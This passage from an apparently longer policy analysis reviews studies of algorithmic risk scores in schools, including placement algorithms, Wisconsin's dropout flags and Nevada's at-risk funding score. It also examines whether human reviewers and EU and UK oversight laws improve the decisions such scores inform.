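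If a college could record the missing fact, it can add it to the score instead of relying on advisers to correct for it. Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2021), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, tested this with 12,544 students at community colleges in New York State. The colleges normally used a placement test to place students in college-level or remedial courses. Remedial courses cost tuition but don't count towards a degree. The researchers built an algorithm that added school marks and other facts, such as the time since a student left school, and randomly assigned each student to one of the two methods. Teaching staff set the algorithm's thresholds to keep pass rates unchanged.

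| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Students the algorithm placed higher than the test would have | 15% | 49% |
| Students the algorithm placed lower than the test would have | 8% | 6% |
| Rise in the share of students passing a college-level course in their first term | 1.9 points | 7 points |
| Pass rate of students only the algorithm would put in a college-level course, compared with those only the test would | 10 points higher | 12 points higher |

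The algorithm placed more students from every group studied into college-level courses. Black students gained more than white students in English, but Hispanic students gained less than white students in maths. The colleges had to build the algorithm from selective labels, because they had college-level marks only for students whom the old system had let into those courses. Bergman and colleagues found that this nearly doubled the prediction error in English but made almost no difference in maths.

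The experiment compared two scores, so it doesn't directly test overrides. About one student in five in the algorithm's group did not follow the placement, but some of them had only postponed the course. The results do suggest that an adjustment that works well with one tool can be a mistake with another. Under the old test, an adviser who moved a student up because of strong school marks would often have been right. Doing the same with the algorithm would count those marks twice, because the algorithm already includes them.

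### Judging before or after seeing a score

In March of a pupil's final year, a Dutch primary teacher recommends one of several secondary school tracks, some vocational and some leading to university. The pupil sits a national test in May. If the result points to a harder track than the teacher chose, the law requires her to reconsider, and she may raise her advice or leave it unchanged. The test measures attainment rather than risk, but fixed cutoffs turn the result into a recommended track, so a teacher who then leaves her advice unchanged is overriding the test.

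*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2026) compares about 27,700 pupils who scored either exactly at a cutoff or one mark below it. A single mark is largely luck, so the two groups should be alike except that teachers had to reconsider their advice only for pupils at the cutoff. Depending on the year and track, teachers upgraded between 3.5 and 19.5 per cent of those pupils. They also made exceptions for up to 2.4 per cent of pupils one mark below the cutoff, upgrading them too.

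The economists defined three types of pupil by how they would fare in the harder track. No one can tell which type a given pupil is, but comparing the two groups gives a rough estimate of how many pupils of each type teachers upgraded because of the test.

| Type of pupil | Extra upgrades per 100 pupils at the cutoff | Share of this type upgraded because of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Would complete the harder track only if advised to start there | 4.4 | At least 6% |
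| Would complete it wherever they started | 1.5 | About 6% |
| Would not complete it wherever they started | 5.1 | At least 7% |

In the main result, the rule raised successful placement in harder tracks by at least 6 per cent while misplacing at least 7 per cent of weaker pupils. The percentages can't be subtracted, because they are shares of different groups and both are minimums. The first group might make up anything from 4 to 68 of every 100 pupils at the cutoff. If it is 68, the 4.4 upgrades per 100 pupils amount to about 6 per cent of the group, and if it is smaller, the share is larger. The middle column is easier to interpret. Teachers upgraded about 10 pupils in 100 because of the test, and roughly half of those pupils did not complete the harder track.

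Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Ichino and colleagues argue that a misplaced pupil suffers a disruptive change of track, while a capable pupil who misses the opportunity to enter a harder track may earn less for life. They conclude that only an unreasonably heavy weight on misplacement would justify banning upgrades. But they tested whether the data rule out a net benefit, which is a lower standard than showing one. For the lower of the two university-bound tracks, the data ruled out a benefit if a misplacement counts for more than about 0.3 of a missed opportunity, a weight that a parent whose child had failed in the harder track might consider reasonable.

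A good test result might also help a pupil directly, by raising his confidence or prompting his parents to press for a later move. The comparison would then count some of that benefit as an effect of the teacher's upgrade. When the economists replaced their main assumption with others that allow for this, the minimum figures hardly changed.

Pupils from immigrant families benefited most from the test. Within each of the three types, teachers who could respond to it upgraded these pupils more often than others, so among pupils who could not complete the harder track, the rule also misplaced immigrant pupils more often. Pupils from poorer households gained less than immigrant pupils, and only in vocational tracks. Just below the cutoff in those tracks, teachers seemed to make exceptions more often for better-off pupils, perhaps because their parents pushed for them. All these comparisons assume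 teachers decided on upgrades using only the facts on file. The estimates may be wrong if teachers also considered how a pupil behaved in class, the kind of private information that could justify an override.

The Dutch rule offers some support for asking people to judge before they see a score. Teachers commit to a view that the score can't have influenced, and the score can still correct advice that was too low. But most teachers kept to their first view. At the cutoff they declined to upgrade almost nine pupils in ten. Douglas County caseworkers who discussed a family before seeing its score also seldom changed their minds. Some of the teachers' refusals were surely right, but the study can't show how many because no group of pupils received automatic upgrades. Nor did any group of teachers see the score first, so the study can't show that judging first works better. The rule also allows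 only upward changes, so nobody knows whether teachers would have lowered advice that was too ambitious.

People who see a score before they judge may stay too close to it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), which The Educator covered in August 2026 in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and asked each teacher to grade it. The teachers also saw which of the five answers were right, so they could work out the correct grade. The researchers randomly varied whether the correct grade was 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, or 2, which made it too lenient, and whether the suggestion appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system.

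| Correct grade | Suggested grade | Average error when a colleague seemed to have suggested it | Average error when an AI seemed to have suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers made larger errors if they believed it came from an AI. The difference was 22 per cent after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, which is the figure news reports give, and 14 per cent in the unadjusted averages. When the suggestion was too lenient, this belief made no clear difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

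The errors that teachers made under both labels are at least as worrying as the difference between them. A teacher who accepted the suggested grade of 5 would have been wrong by 3 points. Teachers who had looked at the list of right and wrong answers were still wrong by about 1.5 points or more on average, whoever seemed to have suggested the grade. They could have done better with some arithmetic and no private information. The suggestion may not have caused all of this error, since no group graded without one and some teachers might have been generous or severe anyway.

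Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the harsh AI because its severity made it look competent. This explanation is shaky because they asked for teachers' opinions of the grader only after the teachers had given their grades, and in both versions teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but these groups' differences from other teachers are uncertain.

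The exercise was also hypothetical. A teacher grading her own pupil knows more about him and has more reason to be careful, though she may be tired and have thirty scripts to mark. In the survey's comments, some teachers wrote that a fair grade should allow for illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home. A grade that departs from the answer key for such a reason would count as an error in this experiment.

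The same team has registered a further trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), to compare teachers who see no suggested grade with teachers who see an AI's grade, with or without an explanation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, will test whether AI help combined with training reduces grading errors and the effect of a pupil's name on the grade.

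### Two scores for the same applicant

The Greek teachers saw scores that were plainly wrong, but a score can be arbitrary without being plainly wrong. Two equally good models may rate the same person quite differently, for instance because they were trained on different years of data. If officials follow whichever score they see, their decision about that person depends on which model was used. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university.

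The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, because it would have been unethical to show admissions officers a deliberately lowered score. Both models predicted the chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. Beside each application, officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. The university used no threshold, and the score came with no recommendation. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first or look at more closely.

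The two models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. Among these 14,305 people, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower one. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The difference in admission rates also did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. Where only 4 applicants in 100 get in, one extra point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the choice of model decided many cases, but it does not rule out harm to some applicants.

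The officers may have read the scores and sensibly discounted small differences, or they may have largely ignored the scores. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't tell these explanations apart. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, but this doesn't show that officers used the scores. Both models were trained on the university's past decisions, so they would predict new decisions fairly well even if no officer had looked at a score.

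The difference matters to anyone who cites this experiment as evidence of human oversight. An officer who ignores every score will never act on an arbitrary one, but she will also miss the strong applicant whom a good score could have brought to her attention. Lee and colleagues warn against treating their result as proof that officers were checking the software.

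## What happens to a student labelled at risk

If a counsellor ignores a flag, it stays on the screen and may still affect the student. It may bring the student extra help, but it may also lower what teachers expect of her or, if she hears about it, what she expects of herself. People outside the classroom may use it too, including police and the officials who distribute school funding.

These effects can offset each other. If tutoring raises flagged students' graduation rate by 6 percentage points and discouragement lowers it by 4, a study of the flag as a whole will show a gain of 2 points, just as it would if the tutoring were weak and nobody felt discouraged. Researchers would have to measure the help alone by offering it to randomly chosen students without revealing any scores. They would measure the effect of teachers' expectations by giving teachers information about students but no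 extra resources, and the effect of students' beliefs by telling the students but not the teachers. They would measure the effect of funding by comparing schools that gained money because of the score with similar schools that did not.

### Wisconsin's red flags

The largest study of such a label comes from Wisconsin, which launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The software used more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, race and family income, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools saw a green, yellow or red (high-risk) label beside each name. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The state advised them to start with the red group, about 11 per cent of pupils.

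*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled yellow and just under 70 per cent of those labelled red. The AUC was 0.80, so the software ranked pupils well.

The percentages from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System were much less reliable than its ranking of pupils. White pupils with a score of about 35 out of 100 graduated on time about 80 per cent of the time. This error does little harm if a school only uses the scores to decide which pupils to help first. But the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defined the score as the likelihood of graduating within four years, so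 a counsellor who took that literally would have expected most of these pupils not to graduate on time.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff, to test whether the red label changed anything. The software labelled pupils red when their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5 per cent, and yellow when it was just above. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff but otherwise change smoothly with the score, the label probably caused the jump. Using 1,888 pupils within one point of the cutoff, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

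Pupils with red labels were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time (95 per cent confidence interval -2 to 11.6 points). A true gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the interval includes zero, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was smaller, at 2.2 points, and just as uncertain.

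*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, published by the news outlet The Markup, says an early version of this result showed that the system had "no effect" on graduation. That goes too far, because the data are about as consistent with a gain of nearly 10 points as with no gain. García Mathewson's later Markup article, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, says more accurately that the researchers couldn't rule out a zero increase.

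The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff. A child with a 30 per cent chance of graduating might gain more from a red label, or less. The estimate also combines every effect of the label, so it can't show whether the gain was small because of weak help or discouragement.

A likely explanation is that flagged students got little effective help. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) reported that the system did little to link a flag to any particular kind of support, and that the state had little power to make schools act on it. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The paper also noted that schools' own lists of struggling students often differed from the software's. Each difference is a possible override, but the lists don't show which students the schools went on to help.

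In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores while it considered other tools.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They built one model from all the available data and another from data about schools and districts alone, such as a school's size and average maths score. They used each model to pick the 11 per cent of pupils it rated at highest risk. Of the pupils picked using all the data, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those picked using only school and district data.

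The researchers argue that help would benefit both groups about equally. For example, if it raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it does so in both groups. They kept this conclusion in the version published in 2025.

This result assumes that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same amount. Suppose instead that help enables one in six of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. For every 1,000 pupils helped, 65 more would then graduate on time if pupils were chosen by individual score, compared with 53 if they were chosen by school. Choosing by school also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10 per cent of pupils fell outside the school-based group even though their chance of graduating was below 90 per cent according to the individual model.

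Wisconsin suits this approach unusually well because its schools are so unequal. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of the students who leave without a diploma. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City. But choosing by school also means that no child gets a label, an advantage that graduation rates don't measure. The state can send money to the school, and teachers who know the pupils can decide who needs help.

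### Why most flags are false alarms

The Markup reported that Wisconsin's system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues' figures imply about 70 per cent. Even a fairly good tool will be wrong this often in such predictions when most students graduate on time.

In 2024–25, 92 per cent of Wisconsin's students graduated on time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Suppose that software flags half of the students who won't graduate on time and only one in ten of those who will. The table shows the results for 1,000 students at that graduation rate and for 1,000 at a struggling school where a quarter won't graduate on time.

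| | 8 per cent won't graduate on time | 25 per cent won't graduate on time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 40 | 125 |
| False alarms | 92 | 75 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 70% | 38% |

In general, if $b$ is the share of students who won't graduate on time, $s$ the share of them the software flags, and $f$ the share of future graduates it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

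When $b$ is small, even a low $f$ produces many wrong flags, because it applies to so many students. For half of the flags to be correct at the statewide rate, $f$ would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent without the software missing any more of the students who need help.

This arithmetic makes it easy to overrate a counsellor's overrides. If she disregarded all 132 flags in the first column, she would be right 70 per cent of the time, because 92 of the students would graduate on time anyway, but the 40 who needed help would not get it. Her overrides show skill only if, given the same amount of help, the students she leaves alone would graduate more often than flagged students in general.

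The Markup also reported that the system was wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Perdomo and colleagues found that its percentages were more accurate for non-white students. At the same score, non-white students were less likely to graduate than white students, so a school working down the list would reach white students before non-white students at equal risk. Both findings can be right, because there are two ways to count false alarms. The figures in this table are invented, except for the shares of students who don't graduate on time, which are close to Wisconsin's in 2019–20.

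| Per 1,000 students | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Won't graduate on time | 60 | 250 |
| Flagged | 80 | 300 |
| Flagged but graduate on time | 56 | 165 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 70% | 55% |
| Share of future graduates who are flagged | 6% | 22% |

A flag on a Black student is more likely to be correct, but a Black student who is going to graduate is almost four times as likely to be flagged. The Markup's finding is consistent with that of Perdomo and colleagues if it refers to the last row of the table, but would be hard to reconcile with theirs if it refers to the row above.

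Which problem is more serious depends on what a flag does. If it brings useful help, the main injustice is that non-white pupils must be at higher risk than white pupils to get the same priority. If it mostly brings stigma, the main injustice is that so many Black pupils who go on to graduate are flagged.

### Whether flags bring useful help

The best evidence that early warnings can help comes from a federal trial in three Midwestern states. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 37 high schools to adopt an early warning system in 2014–15 and 36 to carry on as usual for a year. The trial included 37,671 first- and second-year students. As well as listing students at risk, the system set out seven steps in which a team reviews the data, matches students to support and checks their progress.

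| After one year | Schools with the system | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10 per cent of lessons | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Received a suspension | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

Overall grades were also slightly higher, averaging 2.98 in schools with the system and 2.87 in the others. Perdomo and colleagues' summary of the trial mentions the fall in absence but not the fall in course failures, which makes the results look weaker than they were. But the share of students with enough credits, the measure closest to graduation, did not change. Failing one course doesn't always put a student behind schedule, so the system may have helped students who were in little danger of graduating late.

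It is unclear how the system produced these gains. Nearly all the schools carried out the seven steps poorly. They offered no more kinds of support than the other schools and reviewed their data no more often, though they were more likely to have a team responsible for struggling students. They may have given the same support to better-chosen students, or a phone call from a team member may have been enough to improve attendance. Because the trial tested the whole process, it can't show what the flags contributed. Perdomo and colleagues report similar conclusions from a two-year trial in 41 schools led by Martha Mac Iver.

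A much larger trial in Guatemala could separate the effect of the list from that of the rest of the programme. One group of schools received half a day's training, a manual and a letter from the education minister, while another received all of that and a list of sixth-graders at high risk of dropping out (World Bank, 2025). *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* reports that the programme as a whole reduced dropout between primary and lower secondary school by 1.3 percentage points, at a cost of under $3 per student. Even a small effect may be well worth that cost, especially where nearly 40 per cent of sixth-graders drop out before finishing ninth grade.

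### What teachers expect

A flag could also harm a student by persuading teachers that she will fail. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described the best-known experiment on teachers' expectations in their 1968 book *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. They chose about one in five pupils at a California primary school at random and told teachers that a test had identified these pupils as likely to make sudden progress. A year later, the chosen first-graders had gained about 15 IQ points more than their classmates, and the chosen second-graders about 10 points more. Pupils chosen in the four higher grades showed no clear benefit.

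The psychologist Robert Thorndike replied that the IQ test was unsuitable for such young children. One class had an average reasoning score of about 31 at the start, so low that the test had probably failed to measure the children's ability. Some of the later gains could therefore have been measurement error.

In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments in which researchers gave teachers false information about pupils. How long the teachers had already known the pupils explained much of the disagreement between the experiments. The information affected pupils' results when teachers received it before they knew the pupils, but had almost no effect when they had known them for more than two weeks. In a 2005 review, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations do influence pupils, but usually only a little, and predict results mainly because they are accurate. They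 thought larger effects were possible for pupils from stigmatised groups.

The timing of a flag therefore matters. A teacher who sees a red label in March can weigh it against months of her own experience with the student, but Wisconsin's counsellors used the labels to sort new ninth-graders, often before anyone at the high school knew them.

The Pygmalion experiment, however, raised teachers' expectations, whereas a dropout flag would lower them. The evidence on harmful labels is weaker because researchers can't ethically tell teachers that randomly chosen children are likely to fail. If low expectations did serious harm in Wisconsin, graduation should have fallen among pupils just inside the red group. The data make a net loss of more than about 2 points unlikely, although useful help for those pupils could have offset a larger loss from the label.

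### What students believe about themselves

Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students near Milwaukee, learned from a reporter that the state of Wisconsin was scoring them, as they explain in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). Newton objected that "high risk" does nothing to motivate students to graduate. A label can't directly discourage students who never see it, but they may notice how teachers treat them because of it.

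Massachusetts students saw their test scores along with one of four labels: Warning, Needs Improvement, Proficient or Advanced. Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011) studied the effect of these labels in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* by comparing low-income students in city schools whose maths scores fell just above or just below a cutoff between two labels. They chose cutoffs where the label had no official consequences for the student, so schools did not have to give extra help to those who fell short.

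Tenth-graders who barely earned the label Advanced were 5.1 percentage points more likely to go to college than those who barely missed it. Among students who had not planned to attend a four-year college, the difference was 9.9 points, from about 39 to 49 per cent. Eighth-graders who narrowly avoided Warning, the lowest label, were 2.1 points more likely to go to college, though this difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Narrowly earning Proficient rather than Needs Improvement made no detectable difference in either grade.

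Warning is the label closest to an at-risk flag, and it seems to have harmed students by discouraging them. It affected students who had earned a better label on an earlier test, but not those who had already received a Warning.

Papay and colleagues think students' own reactions caused at least part of the effect, because teachers were unlikely to know which students had planned to go to college. Parents might have known, though, and could have responded as well. The main findings need confirmation because they rest on one clear result from five cutoffs. *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, the 2016 journal version, keeps the conclusion about college.

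They also warn that when a cutoff determines both who is labelled and who gets extra help, comparing people on either side of it mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the help. This makes the Wisconsin result harder to interpret.

Some universities have told students their predicted risk directly. *Keeping an Eye on Students* evaluated warning emails that a German university sent to students with a high predicted chance of dropping out. The emails had no significant effect on average. Students who had been active signed up for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades, while inactive students did not respond. In degree programmes with a fixed structure, the chance of dropping out rose slightly. Taking fewer exams may help students pass the rest, but it can put them behind in these programmes.

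The effect of messaging at-risk students probably depends on the wording and on who receives the message. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites a randomised trial in which motivational messages improved retention among students whom software had given a 31 to 40 per cent chance of completing. The messages encouraged these students rather than telling them they would probably fail. In EdSurge's *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove* (2018), an executive whose company studied early warning systems said that messages had worked at some colleges but had an "almost double-digit negative impact" at others. He recommended praising successes as well as warning of failure. His account gives no details of how the company measured the harm, so it is a reason to test messages before sending them widely, but not an estimate of their usual effect. The trial in Hasan and Khan's *An AI-based intervention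 for improving undergraduate STEM learning* included only 65 students, too few to detect any but very large effects.

### When the score decides the funding

In Nevada, a student's score affects her school's budget whether or not any teacher looks at it. The state pays schools extra for students at risk of not graduating on time, and since the 2023–24 budget year it has identified them with a score from the software company Infinite Campus. The score runs from 50 to 150 and can change daily, according to Education Week (2024). Students whose scores are in the lowest fifth on or around 1 October count as at risk.

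The change directed the money to far fewer children. In the 2022 budget year, when pupils counted as at risk if they were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, the state paid $243 for each of 247,286 pupils, according to Nevada Department of Education figures. In 2024 it paid $3,137 for each of 63,325. Total spending on at-risk pupils rose from about $60 million to $199 million.

Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, found that the score put 46 per cent of Black pupils and 9 per cent of white pupils in the at-risk group. Here, unlike in Wisconsin, the label brings guaranteed money, so a group with a higher share of labelled pupils generates more funding per pupil. But the money goes to the district, and the formula does not ensure that it reaches the pupils who were labelled.

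The list of at-risk pupils also changes quickly. Of the 63,047 pupils who qualified for the money in 2022–23, 27 per cent lost that status within a year because their scores changed, and a slightly larger number of others gained it. If the state had used families' enrolment in public assistance programmes, 12 per cent would have lost it because their enrolment changed. The at-risk count in Washoe County fell by more than a third, while the count in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, hardly changed.

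The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now objects, in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, that a student who improves with extra help loses the funding that paid for it. That will sometimes happen, but a student can also lose the at-risk label because other students' scores have fallen. State law defines at-risk students as the 20% most in need of help to graduate, so about the same number would be labelled even if every student in Nevada were on course for a diploma.

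Tanner and colleagues conclude that the score targets need more precisely than broad categories such as poverty, but they say this assumes that the algorithm is accurate. They show that flagged pupils have much lower test results, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the score already uses academic records. They did not measure whether the extra money improved pupils' chances of graduating. Outsiders will struggle to check the score because the company keeps its method secret. A state lawmaker questioned that secrecy in January 2025, as the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reported.

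School records can also lead to punishment. *The Markup* found that middle schools in Racine, Wisconsin, once used the state's dropout labels to choose pupils for an anti-violence programme that sent disruptive students to a separate classroom. In 2020 the *Tampa Bay Times* reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, was using grades, attendance and child welfare histories to list pupils who might turn to crime. These reports show that such uses happen, but measuring the harm would require comparing listed pupils with similar ones who narrowly missed the list.

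### What disregarding a flag can undo

A teacher who disregards a flag mainly controls what she does next. She can leave the student alone or give the tutoring place to someone the software missed.

A teacher has less control over her expectations of a student once she has seen the label. The Greek teachers graded too close to a wrong suggestion even with the correct answers in front of them. A teacher who decides that a red flag is mistaken may likewise still expect a little less of the student.

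When a teacher decides to ignore a student's at-risk label, her colleagues may not find out. Clune and Knowles described a proposed dashboard that would have let Wisconsin schools add names to the at-risk list or remove them. Without such a tool, next year's teacher sees the red label but not the reason for ignoring it.

If a student has heard about the label, an adult who disagrees with it can tell them so. Townsend's counsellor would not recommend her for advanced courses because her grades had been uneven. The counsellor formed this low expectation without software. Newton and Townsend's parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she took two of the courses and enjoyed them. One success doesn't show how often encouragement can repair the damage, but teachers can offer it at no cost.

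A teacher can't correct how others use the score. Even if a Nevada teacher knows that a boy with a good score is about to drop out, her district gets no at-risk money for him. And if a sheriff's office has already copied a pupil's record, a teacher's opinion won't take the pupil's name off the office's list.

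## Legal duties to keep a human reviewer, and whether people can carry them out

From the end of 2027, European Union law will require organisations that start using certain risk scores to assign trained people to oversee the software and give them the power to override it. British data protection law and a leading American court ruling also rely on human judgement to make scores acceptable. None of these rules requires an agency to prove that its reviewers improve decisions, and Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that most reviewers can't improve them.

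### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides human oversight between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it, such as a court or a school.

Article 14 deals mainly with the provider. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

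Article 26 covers the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, overseers must have competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and, outside law enforcement, tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them.

These duties make a reviewer more likely to be able to act on her doubts about a score, but they do not guarantee that she knows anything the score leaves out. Neither article sets a rate at which overseers must catch wrong scores, or requires anyone to measure it. A regulator could read such a duty into the word "effectively", but could also accept a weaker standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm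 that a call screener has an override button and has attended a course, but not that she overrides scores in the right cases.

The Act's record-keeping rule could also hinder such studies. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. An agency that kept them for only six months could not later compare its staff's overrides with foster care placements over two years, or with graduation four years later.

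Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is enough. The duty falls on the provider (here, a software company), but over-reliance also depends on conditions that the deployer controls, such as a probation officer's caseload.

No court or school has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A court that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply.

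### Which scores count as high-risk

The European Commission published its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The table applies the draft to the kinds of tools that courts, schools and child protection agencies use.

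| Use of the system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Estimating the risk of reoffending for a criminal court, prison or probation service | Yes |
| Placing students in a course level or programme | Yes |
| Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Tracking students' engagement and progress to inform teachers | No |
| Flagging students who may drop out | Not listed |
| Deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate | Not listed |

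A dropout flag used only to decide which pupils a counsellor should talk to looks much like the progress-tracking software that the draft leaves out of the high-risk category. But the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes in that category software that classifies pupils with special needs and recommends a placement. Dropout scores would probably be high-risk too if a provider sold them as a way to assign pupils to a separate programme, which is how middle schools in Racine, Wisconsin, used theirs.

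It is harder to tell whether the Act treats child protection screening as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and no heading mentions child protection. The closest heading covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples such as unemployment benefit, social housing and home care, where the software affects whether people get something they need. A hotline score affects whether an investigator visits a family, which usually hasn't requested any service. A tool that rationed places on a parenting programme would fit the heading better.

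Two other headings might apply. One covers software that sorts emergency calls, but the examples on the same page concern ambulances, police and other first responders. The other covers software that estimates someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only when law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it. For now, a European agency could plausibly argue that a tool like Allegheny County's is not high-risk. If that argument succeeded, the Act's oversight rules would not cover some of the most serious decisions about families.

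Many older court tools may also fall outside the Act because its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. This could exempt a points list that a committee drew up by hand, but a list whose points came from a statistical model is harder to classify.

### When a decision counts as automated

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal justice authorities.

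Because the law covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could seemingly avoid it by having an official approve each result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could lose the law's protection, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA denied making any decision.

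The judgment did not define "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Judges who reject a bail tool's advice to detain more than half the time, as in the mid-Atlantic city, would be unlikely to count as drawing strongly on it. The case concerned a private lender, so applying the judgment to a public agency requires an argument by analogy.

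Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can define meaningful involvement more closely by regulation. The Act also permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

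Both laws are useful against a reviewer who approves everything, but neither provides a way to distinguish a good reviewer from a careless one. Suppose a tool recommends the wrong action for 10 of every 100 people, and a supervisor overrides 10 of those 100 recommendations at random. On average, she corrects one mistake and introduces nine new ones, so mistakes rise from 10 to 18. A court might well still find her involvement meaningful if she has read every file and has full authority.

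### American courts and states

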